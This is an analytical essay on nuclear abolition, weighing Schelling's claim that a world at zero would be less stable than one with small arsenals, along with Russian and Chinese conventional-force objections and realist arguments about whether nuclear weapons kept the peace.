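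Iran refused in November, telling the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. This excuse serves Iran's interests, but inspection can also help an attacker choose targets, as it can with virtual arsenals. Since the 2025 war, inspectors have visited only the power reactor at Bushehr. Force delayed Iran's program by some months but also led to the loss of inspectors' access, without which nobody can confirm how long the delay was.

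By early December neither side was seeking a settlement. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and President Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. Iran's parliament is also considering a fast-track bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of the bill's supporters want Iran to change its official policy against nuclear weapons at the same time. Under the rule Perkovich and Acton proposed, a state that inspectors had found in breach could not leave. Article X of the treaty has no such rule, and if the bill passes, Iran need only give three months' notice.

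## Whether zero is less stable than small arsenals

If enforcement fails or comes late, each government has to protect itself, and at zero the obvious way is to rebuild its nuclear weapons before a rival does. Schelling thought this made a disarmed world more dangerous than one with small arsenals, in which each nuclear-armed state keeps some tens to a few hundred weapons. The dispute is mainly about crisis stability, meaning the absence of pressure to strike or rearm first when war seems near.

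### Schelling's argument

Schelling put much of his 2009 essay in the form of questions, but the argument underneath has five steps.

1. Governments cannot abolish the capacity to make nuclear weapons.
2. When a major war starts or looks likely, each government has to assume that its rivals will use that capacity.
3. Whoever gets the first few weapons can force the others to stop rearming, or destroy their means of doing it.
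4. Governments will therefore find out where their rivals would rebuild and prepare to attack those places.
5. In a crisis, then, it pays to rearm early and strike first.

His historical evidence was the Second World War. Nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. He saw no reason why governments fighting another war on that scale would not build them again, now that they know how.

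He imagined the winner of a rearmament race bombing the enemy's nuclear plants and demanding surrender while it continued to build weapons. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let in teams to search for its nuclear laboratories and material, or it might kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. He wrote that people still speculate about whether, if Germany had held out, the United States should have used one of its first bombs on Berlin and demanded that inspectors be let in to destroy the German program. Each of these governments would say it was acting in self-defense.

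To avoid losing a race to rearm, a dozen or more countries would keep mobilization plans ready for immediate use, with target lists and regular drills. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war."

The political scientist Charles Glaser made a similar argument about "the instability of small numbers". According to *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (Sagan, 2009), Glaser and Schelling feared that nuclear use would become more likely both in the last stages of disarmament and afterwards. States would race to rearm in any later crisis, and the winner could use its weapons with less fear of retaliation.

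Simple arithmetic shows why small arsenals might avoid this. Suppose two rivals have 200 weapons each and one secretly builds ten more. If it then attacks and destroys 90 percent of the other's force, 20 weapons survive to strike back, and the extra ten have made almost no difference. If both states had started with none, the same ten weapons would give the state that built them a nuclear monopoly.

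The safety of an arsenal of 200 weapons depends on whether the weapons can survive an attack. Schelling recalled that the United States took a couple of decades, beginning in earnest in 1957, to replace exposed bombers and missiles with forces that an enemy could not destroy in one attack. He did not want governments to give up that achievement for arrangements that nobody had analyzed as carefully.

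### How well the replies work

Few of Schelling's critics deny that some capacity to rebuild would survive, but they disagree about how much. In *Toward a nuclear-weapons-free world*, Lodgaard (2009) wanted governments to go "below zero" by eliminating the fissile material made for weapons, putting the rest under strict international control, dismantling the weapons plants and moving their staff to other work. He shared much of Schelling's fear about a world of virtual arsenals, where governments that suspected each other would race to shorten the time they needed to rearm. He also thought that one state was more likely to gain the power to disarm another in such a world than among today's nuclear forces.

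Going below zero would help a great deal in a short crisis. If every former nuclear power needed two years to make a bomb, a crisis like the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would end long before anyone could rearm, and starting would achieve little except to alarm the other side. It would help much less in a long war. The Second World War lasted six years, and the American bomb took about five years to build from scratch. A government fighting for survival over several years could rebuild from almost any position, so Schelling's claim about crises is weaker than his claim about wars.

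Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, disputed the idea that governments would expect each other to rearm. He argued that they would weigh the costs and benefits first, and that the "urge to preempt" need not be irresistible. He thought only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter, so those two would need a stable geopolitical arrangement, though not "eternal harmony". He assumed a disarmed world would already have such an arrangement, since the two countries would not have disarmed without it.

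An arrangement good enough to produce a treaty may not last as long as the treaty. In *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, Reppy and Kelleher (2017) summarized a series of workshops on how to reach very small arsenals safely. They began the project in early 2014 and reported three years later that Russia's annexation of Crimea, North Korean tests and other events had worsened the outlook for disarmament. They concluded that any plan has to survive such shocks, because more are certain to come.

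Harald Müller, who proposed the concert of great powers, criticized Schelling and Kenneth Waltz in 2013 for drawing confident lessons from the past about a world that has never existed. According to Reppy and Kelleher, he considered it a logical flaw to imagine a world near zero as today's world with the weapons removed. Getting there would take a long time and would change political relationships, institutions and norms. The subtitle of Müller (2017), *Icon off the mark*, calls Schelling's argument a "nuclear disarmament scare". Müller is right that Schelling put today's suspicions into a very different future. But if relations improved that much, small arsenals would also be much safer than they are now, so the improvement does not favor zero over small arsenals.

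The critics' best replies are about what a few nuclear weapons can achieve. Bollfrass drew on the writer Ward Wilson, who argued that destroying cities has never won a war. Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Japan's surrender in 1945 is the obvious counterexample, although the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week that atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities.

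Perkovich and Acton make a more careful version of this argument. They think a "nuclear renegade" could not hold territory or impose its will for long, because other states would mobilize against it and, if necessary, rebuild their own weapons. They read history as showing that nuclear weapons only protect their owner from attack and cannot shield a conquest. Air forces and missile defenses could also blunt a small arsenal. They expect the renegade to end up isolated and the combined power of the other states to prevail.

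This works well against a medium-sized state that wants to seize a neighbor's province. It works less well against one great power at war with another, because other countries might be unable or unwilling to act together against the offender. It also doesn't address Schelling's fear that the first few bombs would fall on the enemy's nuclear plants, since a few bombs are enough for that.

Sagan expected governments at zero to enforce the rules more firmly than they do now. Today some leaders can reassure themselves that larger arsenals would deter a nuclear-armed North Korea or Iran. Without those arsenals, every major power would fear a new nuclear state. Sagan credits the argument to a critic of abolition, Glaser, and his 1998 article *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament*. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the same fear that made governments join in sanctions might make them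 reopen their own weapons plants.

Sagan also saw some value in what Schell called weaponless deterrence. Quinlan had objected that it relies on "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan answered that a world with many nuclear arsenals relies on wisdom even more, and that failures of wisdom would do less damage if nobody had the weapons ready.

### An invented example with two states

An example that none of these writers uses shows what the disagreement depends on. Two former nuclear powers, A and B, are in a crisis at zero. Each must decide whether to hold back or rearm without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives A's losses, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative.

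| | B holds back | B rearms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0 | b (A is caught behind) |
| **A rearms** | e (A is blamed and isolated) | c (both race) |

Let p be the chance, in A's judgment, that B will rearm. On average, holding back costs A p·b, and rearming costs p·c + (1 − p)·e. Holding back is the better choice as long as

p < e / (e + b − c).

| | e | b | c | A holds back while p is below |
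|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 20 | 10 | 17% |
| Being caught behind does less harm | 2 | 12 | 10 | 50% |
| Rearming alone brings more isolation | 6 | 20 | 10 | 38% |
| Both changes | 6 | 12 | 10 | 75% |

Suppose A normally puts p at 5 percent, and satellite pictures of unusual traffic at B's old weapons plant raise it to 25 percent. B learns that A is alarmed and raises its own estimate. In the starting case both rearm and each loses 10, although both would have preferred to lose nothing. If b were 12, both would wait for better information.

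The limit depends heavily on how bad it is to start late. If each week of delay makes a race one unit worse for the late starter, a government that starts ten weeks after its rival has b = 20, and one that starts two weeks after has b = 12. Inspectors who noticed a restart within two weeks instead of ten would raise the limit from 17 to 50 percent. Protecting the rebuilding program from attack would also lower b, as would missile defenses or allies who promised to help.

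Keeping weapons laboratories ready would let a government catch up faster and lower its b. But the rival would see the preparations and raise its estimate of p, which is how Lodgaard's hedging race would start. Slowing every country's rearmament avoids that problem. If B's first weapon is three years away, A has time to catch up or organize sanctions, even if it learns of B's program months late.

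Schelling proposed a way out of a rearmament race that his critics mostly overlooked. Once a race began, the two sides might agree to each build a small deterrent quickly, under the same inspectors who had verified disarmament. Neither would fall behind, and both would end up with small arsenals again. It is hard to imagine two governments negotiating this during a crisis, but a disarmament treaty could set the terms in advance.

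The example covers only governments that rearm out of fear. For a government that expected to gain from a monopoly, e would be negative, and it would rearm no matter how peaceful it believed its rival to be. The isolation that Perkovich and Acton describe matters most for such a government, because only the prospect of heavy penalties could make e positive.

With 200 weapons on each side, falling ten or twenty behind hardly matters, so b is barely larger than c. If the difference were 0.1 and e were still 2, the limit would be 95 percent. Hardly any rumor would then justify a race, which is the advantage that Schelling and Glaser claim for small arsenals. But the example also assumes that mutual restraint has no downside, which is not true of states that keep nuclear weapons, because every year they run some risk of using them.

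### The dangers of small arsenals

An arsenal can be small enough to tempt an attacker. Lodgaard thought that a state with about 30 weapons might doubt its ability to retaliate. Suppose a first strike destroys four-fifths of a force, one in five of the surviving missiles fails, and defenses stop half of the rest. A force of 200 weapons would then land 16 on their targets, while a force of 30 would land two or three. A government with so few weapons might strike early because it expected to lose them otherwise.

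Lodgaard therefore wanted the nuclear powers to stay in the low hundreds of warheads until they had dismantled their weapons industries, and then go straight below zero. This would avoid both the unstable range just above zero and the virtual arsenals just below it.

Better missile defenses would widen the range of arsenal sizes that are dangerous. Reppy and Kelleher cite George Lewis, an American specialist on missile defense, who expects trouble once the largest nuclear powers have fewer than about 500 weapons, unless governments limit the defenses. Schelling also worried about proposals to store warheads away from their missiles, which would give small arsenals the same weak points as virtual ones. The small arsenals he praised were ones that could survive an attack, and many steps governments might take in the name of safety would make them more vulnerable.

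Small arsenals also carry a risk of accidents and lapses. In 2007 an American bomber carried nuclear missiles by mistake, and the base that had lost them did not notice for 36 hours. Reppy and Kelleher report that in 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got into the Y-12 weapons complex at Oak Ridge and went undetected for two hours. They also report that the Air Force for some time had only one wrench of a kind needed to service its long-range missiles, and sent it from base to base by FedEx. These failures happened after nuclear work had lost much of its prestige. Fewer weapons would mean fewer opportunities for mistakes, but a government that kept a small arsenal in the background would have to expect similar neglect.

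Leaders might also use a secure arsenal to make threats. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling himself sent President Kennedy a memo on nuclear strategy. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a study of Schelling's ideas, the historian Gavin (2026) recounts that the memo treated nuclear weapons as a way to raise the risk for the enemy, with little regard for what they destroyed. This implied that the United States should be ready to fire one at Soviet territory as a signal. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the memo made a "deep impression". Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, later called the approach a "mug's game": "If 3 used, they might use 6; then you hit them with 12."

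Gavin argues more broadly that Schelling recommended both stability and coercion, although each undermines the other. Secure arsenals remove the fear of a disarming strike, but they do not stop a government from deliberately creating danger to get its way. Several recent books go further and question whether mutual deterrence does much to reduce competition between nuclear rivals. A review of them, *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), accepts part of this argument but maintains that the fear of losing control still restrains governments from war.

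Small arsenals might also grow, or more countries might acquire them. Lodgaard compared disarmament to European integration, where people have long asked whether the process can stop halfway without collapsing. He expected that if the United States and Russia settled at 1,000 weapons each and lost interest in further cuts, more countries would consider getting the bomb, which might lead others to rearm.

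In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, Sagan wrote that the alternative to zero is "a world with many more nuclear-weapons states" and more chances for terrorists to steal or buy a bomb. CSBA, a Washington defense research group, responded to such arguments that past evidence gives little reason to think other countries follow when nuclear powers cut their arsenals. It added that deep cuts might even encourage new states to build weapons, because a small arsenal would count for more.

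In 2009 Schelling wrote that there was "no sign" of a nuclear arms race among the existing powers, and that nobody should trade away this "nuclear quiet". Lodgaard's figure for China at the time was 179 operational weapons, and SIPRI's current estimate is 620 warheads. The two counts are not quite comparable, but China's arsenal has clearly grown. With no treaty limiting Russia and the United States and usable stockpiles rising, the quiet Schelling wanted to preserve has largely gone.

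### Comparing the two risks

Schelling compared zero with a well-managed nuclear world, while Sagan compared it with a badly managed one. Both comparisons are fair, but they answer different questions. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) separates them by distinguishing "unstabilized" nuclear competition, "stabilized" nuclear competition, and "disarmed" competition. As the last term implies, rivalry would continue at zero.

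Perkovich and Acton write that a cautious government, before giving up its last weapons, would want to be confident that the risk of even a small breakout was lower than the risk that deterrence would fail if it kept a few. They add that Israel's confidence would depend partly on getting enough warning from intelligence to win a race to rearm.

A state should care about how bad each failure would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that small arsenals carry a 0.1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, and that such a war would use 200 weapons. At zero, suppose the chance of a rearmament race is 1 percent a year, and one race in five ends with somebody using ten weapons. Over a century, the chance of nuclear use would be about 10 percent with small arsenals and 18 percent at zero, but the average number of weapons used would be about 20 with small arsenals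 and two at zero.

On these numbers, zero would be less stable than small arsenals but less destructive on average, so a defender of abolition could accept most of what Schelling says about nervous governments and still prefer zero. The two averages would be equal if both sides kept building after the first explosions, as Schelling expected, and used 100 weapons instead of ten. The calculation also leaves out wars fought without nuclear weapons, which would count heavily against zero if nuclear weapons have been preventing war between great powers.

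### Evidence that could decide it

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence about the risk of keeping weapons than people often assume. If the risk had been 0.1 percent every year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been 92 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 44 percent, and at 3.6 percent, 5 percent. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk of 1 percent a year, which would make nuclear use more likely than not over a century.

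That range could narrow as governments release more records of false alarms and crises. But Reppy and Kelleher cite the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who argues that Schelling treated luck as if it were a risk that governments could estimate and manage. If he is right, historians may learn how often the world came close to nuclear war and still be unable to estimate how likely it was.

There is no record of a world without nuclear weapons in which states knew how to rebuild them, since nobody had built one by 1939. The nearest evidence comes from states that could build a bomb and have not. Iran was in this position in June 2025, when two nuclear-armed states bombed its nuclear facilities, much as Schelling predicted rivals would. The attacks also weaken the scholar Anne Harrington's claim, quoted by Reppy and Kelleher, that Iran's program deterred intervention without a bomb.

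Iran's response fits Schelling's account less well. As far as anyone knows, it has not built a weapon, even after a second and much larger war. That might mean governments under attack are less quick to build a bomb than he supposed, or only that Iran could not build one while its enemies were watching. Its enemies also had nuclear weapons, so they had less reason to fear its first bomb than disarmed rivals would.

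Schelling wanted analysts to work out in detail what each side could do in a crisis, on what schedule, and how visibly. Officials could war-game such crises, sometimes with weapons materials stored in vaults and sometimes with Lodgaard's deeper cuts. Zero would look more stable if players usually waited for better information after a suspicious report, and small arsenals would look more stable if they usually reopened their plants. Games are weak evidence because the players' cities are not at risk, but they would show which rules make players nervous.

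Governments could also test inspectors more directly before giving up their last weapons. Under Lodgaard's sequence, they would dismantle their weapons industries while they still had low hundreds of warheads. By prior agreement, one government could then secretly restart a small part of its old complex to see how long inspectors took to notice. If inspectors missed it, the other governments would still have their arsenals.

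## Conventional military superiority as a barrier for Russia and China

The governments Schelling describes fear one another's hidden or rebuilt bombs. Russia has an objection to zero that would remain even if no state ever cheated. Its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States and its allies, and its nuclear weapons make up for the difference. If every state gave up nuclear weapons, that difference would matter more, and the United States, whose former statesmen proposed abolition in 2007, would gain the most.

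American officials knew this argument because NATO had relied on it during the Cold War, when it used the threat of nuclear weapons as an equalizer against the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe. Les Aspin, a defense secretary under Clinton, pointed out that the United States now had unmatched conventional power while its enemies might acquire the bomb: "We're the ones who could wind up being the equalizee." Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) quote Aspin in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* and argue that Obama also understood that American power would be unrivalled without nuclear weapons.

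SIPRI estimated that in 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces, China $314 billion and Russia $149 billion. These figures understate what China and Russia can buy, since soldiers and weapons cost less there. Even so, no other country can send as much force as far from home as the United States.

### Russia's objection

Official Russian policy treats nuclear weapons as protection against conventional war as well as nuclear attack. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) aims to deter "aggression", which includes aggression against Russia's allies in a translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024) at the U.S. Naval War College. Nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralize dangers including missile defenses, shorter-range missiles and alliances whose bases move closer to Russia's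 borders, according to a translation by MEMRI, an American group that monitors foreign media.

In September 2024 President Putin announced that Russia would probably reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy's conventional attack created "a critical threat to our sovereignty" (Liang and Mutalov, 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). The 2020 policy had required a threat to the existence of the state. Harvard's Belfer Center confirms that the text Putin signed in November widened the conditions for nuclear use.

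*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, calls the new policy another attempt to intimidate NATO and discourage support for Ukraine, though it also says the text reflects the weakening of Russia's conventional forces. Concern about Russia's conventional weakness is much older than the war. In February 2010, less than a year after Obama's Prague speech, a Carnegie Endowment analysis described Russia as a conventional underdog in both Europe and Asia for the first time ever. Military reform had done more to dismantle the old army than to build a new one, and China had been buying many more Russian combat aircraft than Russia's own air force had. The analysis concluded that, if nothing else changed, a world without nuclear weapons would be safe for American conventional power.

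The Russian foreign-policy scholar Sergei Karaganov wrote in *Global Zero and Common Sense*, published in Russia in Global Affairs, that many people dismissed the 2007 proposal as a ruse to make the world vulnerable to American military power. He knew the four men behind it and respected their initiative. In a later essay, translated by MEMRI, he was more suspicious, writing that the supporters of zero included idealists but also "super-cynical realists" who wanted to make American military superiority politically usable. Even if Shultz and his colleagues were entirely sincere about terrorism and proliferation, zero would still deprive Russia of its answer to NATO's air forces.

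### China's objection

In his reply to the Adelphi paper, the Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang accepted this argument for Russia but rejected it for China. China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and he wrote that it does not intend to use them to make up for weaker conventional forces. He thought the Adelphi paper implied that China would use its arsenal to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, and he called this "a gross mistake".

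If Pan is right, China would lose little at zero, because it needs nuclear weapons only against other countries' nuclear weapons. Conventional forces would still be an obstacle to getting there. A country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first can retaliate only if part of its arsenal survives the first attack. Perkovich and Acton cite the American analyst Larry Wortzel, who found that Chinese military thinkers feared a conventional attack on their missile forces that would leave the country without a deterrent. Missile defenses might then stop any missiles that survived.

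A first strike hurts a small force more than a large one, and a fixed stock of interceptors adds to the small force's disadvantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has 20 missiles that can reach the United States and a surprise attack destroys all but four. If the defender has 40 interceptors and each has an even chance of a hit, it can fire ten at each missile, and almost certainly none will get through. If China starts with 300 missiles and the attack destroys the same share, 60 survive, the interceptors stop about 20 of them and 40 arrive. Defenses too weak to stop a large arsenal could therefore neutralize a small one, which gives China a reason to build more missiles and Russia a reason to stop cutting its own.

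China has also relied on secrecy. Perkovich and Acton explain that if Washington does not know exactly how many Chinese weapons there are, or where, it cannot be sure of destroying them all and must allow for losing a city or two. Uncertainty about American missile defenses also makes Beijing reluctant to declare its fissile material or cap its forces, both of which a verified path to zero would require.

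Pan listed eight things that the United States and Russia should do first, including taking nuclear weapons off alert, promising not to use nuclear weapons first, eliminating short-range ones and giving up strategic missile defenses. None of the eight would limit conventional forces, which fits his account of what China's arsenal is for. But Chinese analysts connected with the armed forces and the nuclear-weapons establishment privately told Perkovich and Acton that they gravely doubted whether China could feel secure without a small arsenal able to survive an attack. Some Chinese strategists also questioned whether China's no-first-use promise should apply in a confrontation over Taiwan, although Pan complained that Western media had quoted such people inaccurately.

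Perkovich and colleagues think China's recent nuclear buildup suggests it fears that Taiwan would be more likely to declare independence, with American backing, if China had no nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this fear is behind the buildup, since the same missiles would both deter an American nuclear strike and make an American president hesitate to enter a conventional war.

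### Enforcement against reassurance

A ban needs somebody strong enough to enforce it. At zero, the enforcers would have only conventional weapons, and the best of these are American aircraft and missiles, guided by satellites, that can hit a workshop on another continent. Russia and China would probably want limits on these forces before they disarmed. Perkovich and Acton acknowledge that if the United States had given up some of its best strike forces on the way to zero, it would be less able to deter or defeat a breakout.

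A conventional force may be able to stop a small state from rearming without being large enough to frighten a great power. In June 2025 the United States sent seven B-2 bombers against Iran's enrichment plants, after Israel had weakened the country's air defenses. A treaty could cut American long-range strike forces far below their present size and still leave enough for another such attack. But if Russia were rebuilding its nuclear weapons, only a force able to defeat Russia would be enough, and Russia would not have disarmed while that force existed. The problem is therefore hardest to solve between the great powers, where a broken ban would do the most harm.

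The same problem affects decisions to use force. Perkovich and Acton think Washington would have to show it was willing to give up military intervention on its own or with a few friends. They quote former defense secretary Harold Brown on the fear that American forces might be used to "intimidate, attack, or overthrow regimes", a fear that makes nuclear weapons attractive to other states. Yet the only enforcers to have moved faster than a breakout so far, Israel and the United States in 2025, acted without authorization. A promise that reassured Moscow and Beijing would rule out such action, and enforcement would again depend on the Security Council.

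Missile defenses pose a similar conflict, but the problem is mainly timing. At zero, effective defenses would help because they could protect everyone against a cheater with a handful of missiles. While arsenals are shrinking, however, defenses make a first strike more tempting, or at least make others fear one. Perkovich and Acton concluded that the great powers would not reduce to very small arsenals until they had agreed on how to manage defenses.

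### Pakistan, Israel and the American allies

Pakistan's case resembles Russia's. It acquired nuclear weapons to compensate for India's larger economy and armed forces, and Perkovich and Acton expected it to demand limits on Indian conventional power before reducing its arsenal. But India also has to balance China, and an Indian army small enough to reassure Pakistan might be too small to hold off China. China, in turn, would size its own forces partly according to what the United States kept in the Pacific, so no two of these countries could settle conventional limits by themselves.

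Israel is an exception to the pattern. It has the strongest armed forces in its region, but it is so small that it fears a single defeat. Perkovich and Acton thought it might conceivably give up its weapons before the other nuclear-armed states did if it had a durable peace with all its neighbors, including Iran, a regional system of mutual inspection, and a ban on fuel-cycle plants in the Middle East. Perkovich and colleagues report that since the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, Israel feels that Iran and its allies would threaten its existence if it had no nuclear weapons.

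Countries under American nuclear protection have the opposite worry from Russia's. Suto and Tosaki, two Japanese specialists who replied to the Adelphi paper, argued that conventional forces deter less well than nuclear ones. In northeast Asia, a government that no longer feared massive destruction might think it could make limited gains by force. Perkovich and Acton had suggested in the paper that the United States and Japan could build up their conventional forces to compensate, or negotiate limits with China. The first option would add to the forces that Beijing already fears. Perkovich and colleagues raise the same question about Europe, where Estonians would have to rely on a NATO without nuclear weapons. They note that since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, German politicians, even in the Green Party, have stopped talking about disarmament.

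### What might remove the barrier

The obvious remedy is to limit conventional forces by treaty. NATO and the Soviet bloc did so in 1990, when they agreed on ceilings for tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, although Russia formally left that treaty in 2023. Negotiators can count tanks, but Perkovich and Acton point out that the American advantage comes largely from collecting and processing information, often through satellites, and there is almost no experience of limiting that. Under a ceiling of 1,000 aircraft a side, for example, an aircraft that can find its target in bad weather would count the same as one that cannot.

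Governments could instead limit what they do with their weapons, and Perkovich and colleagues expect arms control to move in this direction. States would agree, for example, on codes of conduct for satellites and software. But other states would learn of a breach only after it had happened. That might be tolerable while everyone still has a nuclear deterrent, but it would do little to reassure a government about to dismantle its last nuclear weapons.

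Limits on missile defense have a better record. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that set strict limits, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Russian arms-control specialist Alexey Arbatov recalled in an interview with the PIR Center, a Moscow research group, that the United States also rejected developing defenses jointly with Russia and began to deploy them in Europe. Perkovich and colleagues propose a looser rule, under which each power would limit its homeland defenses enough for its rivals to be confident that they could retaliate.

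Settling the disputes that might cause a war would help more than any ceiling on weapons. Perkovich and Acton thought the nuclear-armed states could not consider zero together until the conflicts over Taiwan, Kashmir, Palestine and perhaps Russia's borderlands were resolved or at least stable. They were somewhat optimistic about Taiwan and Kashmir and considered the Russian disputes easier than either. Russia has since seized Crimea and invaded Ukraine, and India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025.

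Arms control may be unable to resolve the dispute over Taiwan. Charles Glaser, quoted by Perkovich and colleagues, argues that even purely defensive weapons for the island would alarm China, because they might encourage the Taiwanese to declare independence. In his view, Washington can either strengthen its commitment to Taiwan, at the risk of a major war, or abandon it, which might invite an invasion. Perkovich and colleagues add that even a democratic China might insist on unification.

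They also suggest that the United States promise not to remove foreign governments, openly or secretly, without UN authorization. They admit this might never convince Putin or Xi, and count more than seventy American-led attempts at regime change during the Cold War alone.

None of these remedies has to come before deep cuts. Perkovich and Acton argue that conventional imbalances do not justify keeping thousands of warheads. As long as each power has some nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and destroy a rival's capital, having weaker conventional forces leaves it no worse off than now. They make an exception for China, which they think could not limit its buildup until the missile-defense problem was solved. On this view, conventional inferiority is mainly a barrier to the last step, from a few weapons to none.

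Arbatov (2019), in *A New Era of Arms Control*, also puts nuclear cuts first, arguing that only continued nuclear arms control can create the conditions for limiting newer weapons and, eventually, for disarmament among all the nuclear powers. In *The Ukrainian Crisis and Strategic Stability* (2022), he suggested that talks could resume while Russia and Ukraine were still moving toward peace. The talks would now have to start from nothing, since New START has expired without a successor.

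### Whether the premise still holds

The argument is stronger for Russia now than it was in 2010. Britain's defence ministry estimated in June 2025 that the war in Ukraine had already cost Russia about a million killed and wounded, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO. The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, whose first strikes killed the country's supreme leader, also showed what superior conventional forces can do to a government without nuclear weapons. It gave North Korea's rulers, who fear removal by the United States and South Korea, an obvious reason to keep theirs.

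China is harder to explain, because its arsenal has more than tripled since the Adelphi paper appeared while its conventional forces have also grown enormously. If nuclear weapons were mainly a substitute for conventional forces, China should need fewer of them. Fear that precision strikes and missile defenses could defeat the arsenal explains the growth better, and Perkovich and colleagues think China's new missile silos may be a response to both. But if China expects to fight over Taiwan, it might also want more warheads to deter the United States from using nuclear weapons there, or from intervening at all.

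American plans have strengthened the first explanation. Earlier administrations designed the country's small homeland defenses to stop missiles from North Korea and Iran. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, with interceptors in space, against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. It may never work as he intends, but Chinese planners have to decide now how many missiles they will need in the 2030s.

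The United States is still best able to defend its own territory without nuclear weapons, but its advantage is less certain close to its rivals' borders. Perkovich and colleagues warn that it might be unable to move its forces in time to defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a Russian attack on a Baltic state. In such places, abolition would favor whichever army was nearest, and America's friends would be among the governments with most to fear from it.

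## The realists' case against Global Zero

Some of the firmest opponents of abolition come from the countries whose conventional forces would gain most from it. In 2007 Harold Brown and John Deutch called abolition a fantasy. They thought the goal was counterproductive even as a distant aspiration, because it would do little to stop proliferation and might weaken deterrence. Kenneth Waltz defended nuclear weapons against Scott Sagan in *The National Interest* in 2010. The next year, in *Foreign Affairs*, the German editor Josef Joffe and the political scientist James Davis argued against what they called a "disarmament bubble".

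Such critics are often called realists, after the school of thought that sees states as rivals with no government above them. Three contributors to the volume that Perkovich and Acton edited made related arguments: Frank Miller, a longtime American nuclear official; the French strategist Bruno Tertrais; and Brad Roberts, an American analyst who later helped shape Obama's nuclear policy. Lowther (2009) made the realist case in *Challenging Nuclear Abolition*, written for the U.S. Air Force's research institute. Between them they make three independent claims: that nuclear weapons have prevented war between great powers, that cutting arsenals does not slow proliferation, and that campaigning for zero does harm now.

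### Whether the bomb kept the peace

Miller points out that Europe's great powers fought one another regularly until 1945, and that even the First World War did not stop them from starting a second. He thinks that governments are no wiser now, but that a victim with nuclear weapons can turn an aggressor's victory into a catastrophe. Lowther makes the same point by noting that the Second World War killed 55 to 70 million people and that there has been no major war since.

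Between 1815 and 1945, Europe's great powers began six wars against one another, about one every 22 years. If wars had kept starting at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since would be about 2 percent. Something probably changed, but nuclear weapons were only one of many changes around 1945.

Doyle (2013), in *Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?*, lists possible causes of the long peace other than nuclear weapons. Many leaders and citizens had lived through two world wars and dreaded a third. Governments joined alliances, Western Europe began to integrate, and East and West kept talking. Doyle, then at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also notes that some scholars doubt the long peace is unusual enough to need a special explanation. No two European great powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914, and the Cold War peace did not outlast that earlier peace until 1988.

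Doyle argues that to show deterrence worked, a historian would have to find a government that meant to attack but held back for fear of nuclear war. Such evidence is scarce. Researchers who used Soviet archives and interviewed members of the General Staff found no intention to invade Western Europe. Doyle's challenge is fair but not decisive, because leaders who know that an attack would be suicidal may never form the intention. Lowther concedes that it is "next to impossible" to establish a causal chain for successful deterrence.

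Political scientists have tested whether nuclear weapons prevent war by comparing pairs of states with and without them. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus reported that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely than other pairs to go to war, though more likely to get into smaller clashes. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out that Rauchhaus's estimates implied such a pair was 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. No real effect is that large, but standard methods can produce absurd numbers when one group contains almost no wars. Using methods better suited to rare events, they found no significant difference in the likelihood of war.

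That does not show that nuclear weapons had no effect. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, but most of these, such as Britain and Pakistan, have nothing to fight about. Perhaps half a dozen are serious rivals, which is too few for any method to measure even a large effect with confidence. Governments also tend to build the bomb when they are already in danger, which makes it hard to separate the bomb's effect from that of the danger. Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to correct for this in 2009 and concluded that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but did little to change whether it fought.

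Both camps cite India and Pakistan. Lowther notes that the two countries fought wars in 1947, 1965 and 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal, but that India held back after terrorists from Pakistan killed 172 people in Mumbai in 2008. He thinks only the fear of nuclear escalation can explain India's restraint. Sagan counters with the Kargil war of 1999, which began when Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz replied that scholars call Kargil a war only because they define one as a thousand battle deaths. Sagan and Waltz were both describing repeated fighting that stops early, and the four days of fighting in May 2025 also fit that pattern.

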